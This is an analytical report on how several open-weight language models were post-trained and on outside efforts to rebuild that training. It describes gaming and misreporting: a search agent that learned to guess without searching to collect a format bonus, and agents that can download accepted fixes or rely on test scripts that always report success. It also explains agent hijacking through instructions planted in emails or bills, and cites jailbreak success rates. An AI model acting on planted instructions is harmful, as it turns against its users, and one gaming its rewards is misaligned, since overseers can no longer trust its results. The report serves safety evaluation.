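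R1's reasoning is another safety weakness. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests where a higher score is safer, R1 without risk control scored 58.0 when graders saw only its final answer and 35.0 when they could see its reasoning. Part of the poor result comes from song lyrics and other copyright cases, which few people would consider dangerous. The 23-point gap still suggests that R1's reasoning often contains harmful material that its answer omits. Hiding the reasoning from users would reduce this risk, but anyone running the model on their own machines can read it.

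DeepSeek also tested R1 in 50 languages and found no language in which it was especially weak. The model had no tools in any of the tests.

Its risk control would need a redesign before it could protect an agent. The keyword filter checks the user's message, which may be as harmless as "summarize my inbox" even when an attacker has planted instructions in an email. The review prompt includes the user's question and the model's answer, but not the results of tool calls. One of the 11 standards even forbids the model from claiming to send emails or transfer files, on the assumption that it can't, though these are ordinary tasks for an office assistant.

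| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | No section on it | Described, with some settings | No section on it | Described, no data size | Named |
| Refusal policy for training | Not given | "Predefined" guidelines, not printed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Developer's safety evaluation | In the R1 paper | Six public benchmarks, own questions, jailbreaks, 50 languages | No section on it | Promptfoo attacks | SafetyBench |
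| Safety tests with working tools | None | None | None | None | None |

### Agent hijacking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested DeepSeek's models as agents. In an evaluation published in September 2025, it found them "far more susceptible" to agent hijacking than leading American models.

CAISI defines a hijacking attack as one in which someone puts malicious instructions into material that an agent is likely to read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The aim is to make the agent do something harmful that its user never asked for, like sending out private data or running malware. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection. Moonshot's red-team table also lists a strategy called "prompt injection", but the Kimi Team describes no test in which the instructions arrived through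 a tool.

In earlier work on measuring this risk, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, each with its own tools. In the bank, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay the latest bill, which might contain a line asking for a second payment to a stranger. The tester can then check the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Because the harm is a change in the environment, no judge has to decide whether the wording of a reply was safe. CAISI tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted these attacks best.

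A weak agent may have a low hijacking rate because it lacks the skill to complete the attacker's task, so a fair test also reports how often the agent completes the user's task. A low rate can also mean a high risk over many attacks. If an agent obeys 5 per cent of planted instructions and encounters 20 of them in a month, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

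According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update and DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

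The choice of models limits what the results show about the five reports. Of the five models, only R1 was tested, and it wasn't trained to use tools, so it could hardly have learned to distrust what they return. The tests also included R1's May update and V3.1, which had further training that the original reports don't cover. Results for DeepSeek's models also can't be applied to Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 or Qwen3, which had different safety training. K2 and GLM-4.5 also had far more practice with tools.

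### Is the comparison fair?

TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of going through the developers' services. It could hardly have done this with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so it probably reached those models through their developers, who may filter requests and answers. If so, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models without protective systems to competitors that had them. The effect on the results could be large, judging by how much risk control helped R1 in DeepSeek's own tests.

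The best comparison is with OpenAI's gpt-oss, because it is an open-weight model that CAISI could run in the same way as DeepSeek's models. If its jailbreak results fall within the range that TechRepublic gives for the American models, outside filters can't explain the gap between those models and DeepSeek's, and an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks through its own training.

The right comparison depends on how the user accesses the model. A hospital that downloads R1 and runs it without a filter needs the results for the bare model, while a customer of DeepSeek's own chat service needs the results with risk control. This distinction doesn't apply to hijacking, because DeepSeek's risk control, as published, doesn't check tool results.

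CAISI's motives are also open to question. It describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes that the evaluation calls Chinese models "adversary AI" and followed a call for evaluations in President Trump's AI Action Plan. An agency with that mission could favour American companies through its choice of models, attacks or headlines without falsifying any result.

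DeepSeek's own figures support the jailbreak finding. Although DeepSeek had an incentive to make R1 look safe and used its own attacks and judge, it recorded a far higher rate of unsafe answers for R1 than for OpenAI's o1. None of the five reports includes a hijacking test, so they offer no similar support for the hijacking result. But AgentDojo and the models' weights are public, so any group with enough GPUs can run its own test.

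CAISI later tested the capabilities of DeepSeek V4. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up. It also named its agent framework and gave a token budget for each agent benchmark. If developers published hijacking scores, outside groups could run the same check for safety. If their results differed from the developer's, the two could first compare frameworks and settings.

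### What the tests reveal about training

A safety test measures the combined effect of all of a model's training, so different training histories can produce the same score. When a jailbreak works, the developer may have done little safety training or trained on other kinds of attack, or later training may have undone earlier safety training.

V3 and R1 share a base model, so something in post-training must account for R1's much higher rate of unsafe answers in DeepSeek's jailbreak tests. Long training on mathematics and code may have weakened R1's refusals. The fine-tuning data could also be responsible, or R1 may have had too little safety training in its last 400 steps. Moonshot's test makes this comparison less clear, because R1 did slightly better than V3 on criminal requests with an iterative jailbreak. However, Moonshot used a later version of V3 and different attacks.

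*DeepSeek-R1* reports capability scores for the intermediate versions of the model but no safety scores, so it doesn't show whether refusals weakened during the reasoning stage or were weak from the beginning. DeepSeek could probably settle much of this question by adding safety scores from data it already has. Those scores would also help anyone who trains an agent with RL decide whether to repeat safety training afterwards.

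Outsiders can make a rougher version of this comparison for models with public base weights. A group could estimate how much post-training as a whole changed K2's behaviour by giving the same harmful requests to K2's base model and the finished K2, though the base model would first need a few example conversations. This wouldn't separate the effect of the attack loop from that of fine-tuning. Outsiders can't make even this rough comparison for the largest Qwen3 model, because its base weights aren't public.

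Tests reveal more about a refusal policy than about the training data behind it. A researcher could ask K2 about forged invoices in 50 ways, from a historian's question to a request for a template, and note where it starts to refuse. With enough of these series, the researcher could roughly describe the policy, and another group could use that description to label its own training data. That group would copy K2's mistakes along with its rules, because the tests can't distinguish answers Moonshot intended from those it didn't.

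Outsiders can learn the least about training from hijacking tests, because the reports give so little to compare the results with. Moonshot could easily have used its tool simulator to plant instructions in simulated results, and a rubric to fail any agent that obeyed them. The "edge cases" that the Kimi Team says its simulator produced might include some of these. If K2 resisted hijacking well, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had been trained on such cases or had generalized from its jailbreak training. A group trying to reproduce that resistance would need to know which, because training against hijacking requires working tools or a simulator, while a jailbreak loop can run in an ordinary chat.

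## What outside groups have managed to rebuild

GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of Zhipu's two models, offers the fairest test of how much the missing details matter. Zhipu released both the base weights and the finished model, so an outside group can train the same base model with its own data and rewards in place of the undisclosed ones, then compare the result with Zhipu's. Amazon and Prime Intellect, a company that develops open RL software, have both done this. Other groups have rebuilt single parts, such as the RL settings, software environments or tool-use data.

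### Two rebuilds of GLM-4.5-Air's post-training

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version, which has eight stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by RL stages for reasoning, competitive programming, instruction following, general tool use, software work and web search. A final stage uses a learned reward model to improve open-ended answers. The team used public datasets and machine-written prompts, with no new human annotation.

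Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe Prime Intellect's earlier version, which went through two rounds of fine-tuning and one RL run on a mixture of tasks, including web search and software repair. Amazon tested all three models itself:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Rufus-Air (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 mathematics competition | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
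| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| BrowseComp | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
| MCP-Atlas (tasks on real MCP servers) | 35.9 | 26.0 | 45.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |

Prime Intellect successfully replaced Zhipu's reasoning stages. In its own tests, which cover only reasoning and knowledge, its model INTELLECT-3 beats Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks. Prime Intellect's agent training worked less well. In Amazon's tests, INTELLECT-3 trails GLM-4.5-Air on software repair, web search and the use of real tools, and Amazon's model beats both on all three. Outsiders could therefore match the undisclosed reasoning training by the end of 2025, but did not match the agent training until autumn 2026.

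Amazon's lead is probably somewhat inflated. It ran most of the agent tests in the framework it had used for training, which was new to the other two models. As with K2 on Terminal Bench, the framework could explain some, but probably not all, of the 15-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. The τ²-bench scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 on the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7 with Claude Sonnet 5. The gap on the telecoms tasks is more trustworthy, because an earlier version of Amazon's model led by about 50 points or more with each of three simulated customers.

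Beating GLM-4.5-Air also doesn't mean that Amazon reproduced it. Amazon didn't generate any of the answers in its fine-tuning data, but the public datasets it used contain text by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, several Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Rufus-Air therefore inherits behaviour from models whose developers withheld details of their training. Zhipu's base weights may also already include its mid-training on agent records. The result shows that outsiders can do without Zhipu's data, but many of these datasets didn't exist in July 2025, so it doesn't show that they could have done so then.

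### Where Amazon's agent ability came from

Amazon published the scores before and after each agent stage, which neither Moonshot nor Zhipu did for K2 or GLM-4.5.

| RL stage | Tasks used | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | About 2,000 | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Software and terminal work | About 4,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | About 2,200 | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |

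The software stage added only two points, and the finished model's score is back at 65.6. Chang and colleagues stopped that stage when they ran out of compute, so longer training might have added more. But the model was already good at repairing software when the stage began. That skill most likely came from the fine-tuning data, which contained about 549,000 examples of agents working on code and 3.6 million of general tool use. The team didn't run SWE-bench Verified right after fine-tuning, so it can't say how much the RL stages between fine-tuning and the software stage contributed.

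Amazon's web-search agent gained more from a change to its framework than from RL. The agent keeps a scratchpad of findings and open questions, and clears older steps from its working history. Turning off the scratchpad lowered the same model's BrowseComp score by 10.7 points, while RL added 3 points. A group that copied the training but not the scratchpad would score much lower and might wrongly attribute the gap to its data.

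Fine-tuning was the largest use of compute that Amazon could account for. It took 512 H200 GPUs 13 days, or about 160,000 GPU hours, which is more than DeepSeek reports for all of R1's post-training. Much of this was unnecessary, because scores on held-out tests stopped rising during the first of three passes over the data. The team continued from a version saved just past the halfway point. Fine-tuning with a single pass would take about 54,000 GPU hours.

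The RL stages ran on 64 to 256 GPUs each. Amazon's sandbox service can run about ten thousand sandboxes at once, roughly the capacity Moonshot reported for K2, and costs around $10,000 a month to maintain. A small company could afford that, although someone would still have to build the service.

Prime Intellect first ran its sandboxes through the normal control system of Kubernetes, the software that Moonshot also used. With thousands of sandboxes active, each command took up to 2.5 seconds to start, so an agent that issued 100 commands could have spent over four minutes waiting. Senghaas and colleagues wrote a gateway that sends commands straight to the sandboxes, and they aim to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine. At that density, Moonshot's 10,000 would need about 40 machines. Moonshot must have dealt with the same bottleneck, but its short description of the environments doesn't mention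 it.

Prime Intellect used 512 H200s over two months for its whole project, including experiments. One RL step covered 4,096 attempts and took about 25 minutes on 480 of those GPUs, or roughly three GPU-minutes per attempt. R1-Zero's answers, which were shorter and used no tools, took a little over one GPU-minute each on older GPUs.

### Working out the reinforcement learning settings

The first R1 report led to so many attempts to reproduce it that a survey of them, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, appeared in May 2025. The work it cites includes RL on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,000 examples and a public dataset of 1.4 million distilled reasoning examples.

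Groups that tried RL at a larger scale ran into problems that DeepSeek hadn't mentioned. *VAPO* (2025) reports that *DAPO* (2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identified one of these, entropy collapse. The model's choices become so predictable that its attempts at a question hardly differ, which leaves RL with little to compare. Zhipu raised GLM-4.5's sampling temperature to counter a similar problem.

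Dynamic sampling, an idea from DAPO, has since become common. The system generates more groups of attempts than it needs and discards any group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Amazon used it for both its general tool-use and software stages.

The revised R1 report supplies most of the missing numbers. Its unusually high ε gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, which probably slows the collapse. But other groups had developed their own remedies by the time DeepSeek published that value. They had also shown that GRPO isn't essential. VAPO, which brings back the second, reward-predicting model, reports better results than DAPO.

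For agents, the larger gap was in GLM-4.5's formula, which lacks the term that corrects for out-of-date attempts. Prime Intellect trained the same base model asynchronously and published a complete objective:

> Average over all tokens of [ w(ρ) × (r − mean r) ], where w(ρ) = ρ if ρ is between 0.5 and 5, and 0 otherwise

ρ is the same ratio as in DeepSeek's formula, taken token by token. If a token has become three times as likely since the attempt, it gets three times the weight. If it has become six times as likely, training ignores it. The system also discards any attempt that more than eight versions of the model have helped to write.

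Even new attempts need the correction. Prime Intellect found that the text-generation software and the training software can assign quite different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters, and that this mismatch could crash a run after several days. Mixture-of-experts models have an extra source of mismatch, because the two programs may send a token through different experts. Amazon recorded which experts were chosen during generation and reused those choices in training.

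An algorithm that works for one group may fail for another. Amazon used GSPO, which limits how far the probability of a whole answer can move, for reasoning and competitive programming, and updated the model only a few times per round of answers. When Prime Intellect tried GSPO on attempts generated by model versions up to eight behind the current one, the reward collapsed. Knowing which algorithm a developer used is therefore of limited use unless the developer also discloses how old the attempts could be.

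Chang and colleagues also tested whether to divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as DeepSeek does and Moonshot doesn't. With this division, a single answer in a group of 16 that beats the rest by 0.1 gets the same advantage, 3.75, as one that beats them by a full point. That is harmless if every reward is 0 or 1. But the LLM judge for Amazon's search agent gave partial credit and didn't always give the same answer the same score, so the division turned small scoring errors into strong training signals. Over the course of training, the agent scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions without the division, and between 49.7 and 58.7 with it, with all other settings the same.

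### Building software environments from pull requests

Moonshot and Zhipu each described their GitHub environments in a few sentences. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides nearly all the detail those descriptions omit. It presents OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python environments from about 12,800 repositories, released with the build files, the test scripts and the software that produced them.

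The team kept pull requests from GitHub repositories with at least five stars, provided each one had a written issue attached and changed something other than tests. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 read each project's set-up instructions, wrote a recipe for a container that could run it, and wrote a script to test the repair. The system then ran the script, which had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. Another agent read the logs for signs of cheating, such as a script that always reports success.

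About 572,000 pull requests went into this process, and 8 per cent of them became working environments. The team then had GLM-4.7, a later Zhipu model, attempt every task four times and kept the successful trajectories from tasks it solved once or twice. Some of the discarded tasks were hopeless because the accepted change didn't fix the reported problem, and others were trivial because the report named the file and the text to change. This left about 13,000 trajectories from 9,000 tasks, or one usable task for every 64 pull requests. Moonshot's "vast amount" of pull requests could have yielded usable tasks at a similarly low rate.

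The environments cost $891,000 to build, about $20 each, and the attempts cost another $576,000. Building the environments cost three times as much as the GPU time for all of R1's post-training, so software environments are expensive to replace even when the method is public.

Published environments also don't always work for others. When Fu's team downloaded SWE-rebench, an earlier public set of 21,300 tasks, about 12 per cent of them failed on its machines even with the correct fix applied. The team also deleted every trajectory that contained the command "git pull", which an agent can use to download the accepted fix.

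OpenSWE covers only Python. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes 32,079 released tasks in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 tasks made from pull requests without relying on a linked issue. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes Alibaba's own pipeline. RL in its environments raised a small Qwen3 model from about 32 to 42 per cent on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The Qwen3 report lacks this kind of result, but Fu and colleagues list SWE-Universe among the industrial projects that have not released their infrastructure.

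### Agents trained in the open environments

Several open agents have now reached the scores that Moonshot and Zhipu reported in 2025. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a fully open training recipe of imitation followed by RL. The results for two other open projects, Scale-SWE and CoderForge, come from a comparison by Fu and colleagues.

| Agent | Starting model | Agent framework | SWE-bench Verified |
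|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSWE-72B | Qwen2.5-72B base | SWE-agent | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Own base, 1.04 trillion parameters | Terminal and editor | 65.8 |
| Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air base | Amazon's own | 65.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | Own base, 355 billion parameters | OpenHands | 64.2 |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B, post-trained | OpenHands | 64.0 |
| OpenSWE-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | SWE-agent | 62.4 |
| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | R2E-Gym | 61.4 |
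| CoderForge | Qwen3-32B | OpenHands | 59.4 |

In the most striking case, Scale-SWE, training on agent tasks nearly tripled the starting model's score of 22.0 in the same framework, without making the model larger. Alibaba's much bigger Qwen3-235B scored 34.4 in Moonshot's tests. Its weakness as a software agent apparently came from a lack of this kind of training rather than from its size.

The scores are useful mainly as a historical record. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, reject correct solutions. Differences of one or two points in the table therefore mean very little. The scores also come from different frameworks, which can change the result. OpenSWE-32B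 scored 62.4 in SWE-agent and 59.8 in OpenHands.

Matching K2 was also easier in 2026 than it would have been in 2025, because stronger open models were available to imitate. OpenSWE's agents learned from GLM-4.7's trajectories without any RL. SWE-Master added RL, which raised its score from 57.8 to 61.4, but as with Rufus-Air, the model had most of its ability before RL began. These projects have overcome the lack of public environments, but they don't show how a developer would produce the trajectories without a better model to generate them, as Moonshot may have had to do for K2.

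Fu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of environments matters. They trained the same models on trajectories from SWE-rebench, from OpenSWE, and from both, and tested them in SWE-agent:

| Source of trajectories | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2 | 63.4 |
| OpenSWE | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Both | 61.4 | 68.0 |

Training on OpenSWE instead of SWE-rebench raised the smaller model's score by 12 points but the larger model's by less than 3. When both train on SWE-rebench, the larger model leads by 13 points. A group that can afford only a small model therefore needs good environments more than a group with a strong base model does. The team attributes the difference to OpenSWE's quality and variety, but OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks as the part of SWE-rebench the team could run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect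 of quality from that of quantity.

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and hadn't levelled off when the team stopped. If that trend continued, each doubling of the steps would add about the same number of points.

### Training without tests

A group that only wants trajectories to imitate might be able to avoid all this expense. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent for $2,000, including the cost of generating its data. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI started with three researchers and 32 GPUs.

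It replaced tests with a comparison between two attempts. A teacher model picks up a random function in some repository, gets a vague hint that something is wrong with it, and makes a change. It then writes a description of that change in the style of a pull request. In a second attempt, the same model sees only the description and tries to make the change again. The score is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second:

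> r = lines that appear in both patches ÷ lines in the first patch

If the first attempt at the calendar library changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r would be 0.6. The method doesn't require a working test setup, so it works on any repository, including private ones.

Shen and colleagues found that trajectories with a partial match were as useful for training as those with a complete match, and that the strictness of the check had little effect at the scales they tried. They suggest that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it shows, such as finding the right file and turning a request into code, even if the final patch is wrong. Outside groups might therefore gain little from knowing Moonshot's or Zhipu's exact rules for filtering trajectories.

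SERA scored 49.5 on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 54.2 with 64,000. The team estimates that reaching the same performance would cost 26 times as much with SkyRL, an RL project, and 57 times as much with SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code and checks the repairs with tests. But SERA scores below OpenSWE-32B, and verification may matter more at higher levels of performance. The team also expects an agent trained this way to come close to its teacher's performance at best. RL can go further, but it needs a way to reward new attempts, and comparing lines would penalize correct repairs that are written differently. RL therefore still needs test suites, and it is the part of K2's and GLM-4.5's training that their reports explain least.

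### Invented tools and search questions

Moonshot's "tens of thousands" of tool-use examples remain private, but outsiders now have a larger public set. *TOUCAN* (2025) introduced 1.5 million examples made with real MCP servers. Prime Intellect trained on 116,000 of them, and Amazon also used the dataset. According to Chang and colleagues, Kimi K2 generated part of it, along with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss. A model trained on TOUCAN therefore partly imitates K2, so the dataset can substitute for Moonshot's missing data, but it doesn't explain how K2 learned to use tools.

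The Kimi Team doesn't explain how its simulator keeps track of state. AgentWorldModel, a public set of 1,000 invented environments with 10,000 tasks, shows one way to do it. Each environment has an ordinary database and about 35 working tools that read and change it. If a task is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, a program can check the database afterwards for the right playlist.

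In the general tool-use stage, Amazon trained its model only in these invented environments, yet the model improved by almost eight points on MCP-Atlas, which uses 36 real servers. Skills learned with invented tools therefore seem to carry over to real ones. It is less clear whether a language model can generate the tools' replies in place of a database, because Amazon didn't train a second model that way, and Moonshot, which did use simulated replies, published no comparison.

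Zhipu has made some of its method for search public by releasing DeepDive, under its Z.ai brand, a set of multi-step questions drawn from open knowledge graphs. *GLM-4.5* describes the same technique but doesn't provide the questions. Prime Intellect had 1,000 DeepDive questions for fine-tuning and 2,200 for RL. It first tested them on a small 4-billion-parameter model, whose reward rose steadily.

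The questions weren't enough by themselves. INTELLECT-3 scored 12.3 on BrowseComp, barely half of GLM-4.5-Air's score. Amazon used about the same number of questions in RL, but its model had already reached 34.2 before RL began. That model's fine-tuning data included three public sets of search trajectories, which may explain its higher score.

Amazon also selected its questions more strictly. It began with 36,614 and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them from memory, with its tools turned off. Of the rest, the model always solved 31 per cent and never solved 16 per cent. The team kept only those the model solved in one to three of eight attempts.

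This kind of selection limits how useful a developer's published task list would be to others. A question that Amazon's model solves one time in four may be too hard for a smaller model and too easy for a larger one. An outside group would have to filter Moonshot's tasks again for its own model, and would need a much larger pool than the one Moonshot finally used.

### Rewards that needed repair

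The outside projects are more open than the original developers about rewards that went wrong. Amazon's search agent at first earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and allowed a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. An agent can still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, and Chang and colleagues say they therefore check the trajectories for this.

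The team also found that a judge's rubrics can do harm if they cover too much. With about ten rubrics per request, including some for optional extras, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to satisfy all of them. Answers became shorter when the team used rubrics only for what a response must do. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify which of its rubrics were mandatory, and this experiment suggests that the choice would noticeably affect the model's style.

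The evidence on judges for agent tasks is mixed. *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a way to build environments by recombining parts of existing ones, reports that AgentWorldModel's developers got better results by combining checking programs with an LLM judge than by using the programs alone. Amazon used no judge and instead dropped every task that neither a strong model nor its own model ever passed, since some of those tasks' checks were probably broken. If filtering works as well as a judge, outside groups can avoid one of the components that the reports specify least, but neither project compared the two on the same model.

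### Starting models and automated post-training

The starting model can easily matter more than anything a group does to it. Before doing any training of its own, the LegoEnv team tested three successive 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same benchmark, and the models scored 3.2, 16.0 and 37.6. A recipe that seems to fail on one release may work on the next simply because the newer model succeeds often enough to give RL successful attempts to reinforce.

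LegoEnv also shows how little compute a single RL experiment now takes. The team trained the newest of the three on 1,516 prompts, using 128 GPUs for about 34 hours, or some 4,400 GPU hours. It skipped fine-tuning so that any change in the score would come from RL alone. Before comparing models, it checked its set-up by running GLM-5.2, which scored 25.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

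Engineers' time is harder to save, but AI agents can now do some of the work. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small base model and has to post-train it. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that a system built on GLM-5.2 raised the average score of Qwen3-4B's base model on seven tasks from 4.5 to 35.7. Alibaba's own post-trained version scores 44.8, so the system recovered about three-quarters of the improvement without Alibaba's recipe. On one task, its model beat Alibaba's by 92 to 84. Alibaba had an advantage in this comparison because it distilled its small models from its largest ones. Nobody has shown that an agent can do the same for a model of GLM-4.5-Air's size, where a failed run costs far more.

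### Safety stages

The two full rebuilds do little to reproduce the safety stages. Prime Intellect describes no stage devoted to safety and reports no safety scores. At Amazon, Chang and colleagues aimed their last stage partly at harmlessness, and they acknowledge that none of their earlier stages checks final answers for harmful content. For the last stage, they took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, and scored the model's answers with an open reward model. They measured the effect on writing and difficult requests but not on refusals or jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether the stage made the model safer.

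Some of Amazon's other choices could have made the model refuse more or less often. To prevent excessive refusals, the team removed some of the instruction-following examples in which the model should decline. The team also trained the model to keep to its system prompt when a user argues against it. This is related to resisting instructions planted in tool results, but here the challenge comes from the user.

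Both companies isolate the agents' code from their own machines. Amazon gives each agent a separate virtual machine, and Prime Intellect puts an extra software layer between the sandbox and its host computer. This protects the developer while an untrained agent experiments, but it doesn't teach the agent to behave safely.

Fu and colleagues tested whether software training changed their models' other abilities and found gains in mathematics and science, but they ran no safety tests either. Amazon has versions of its model from before and after each stage of agent training, so it could run the same jailbreak and hijacking tests on each version to check whether the training weakens refusals.
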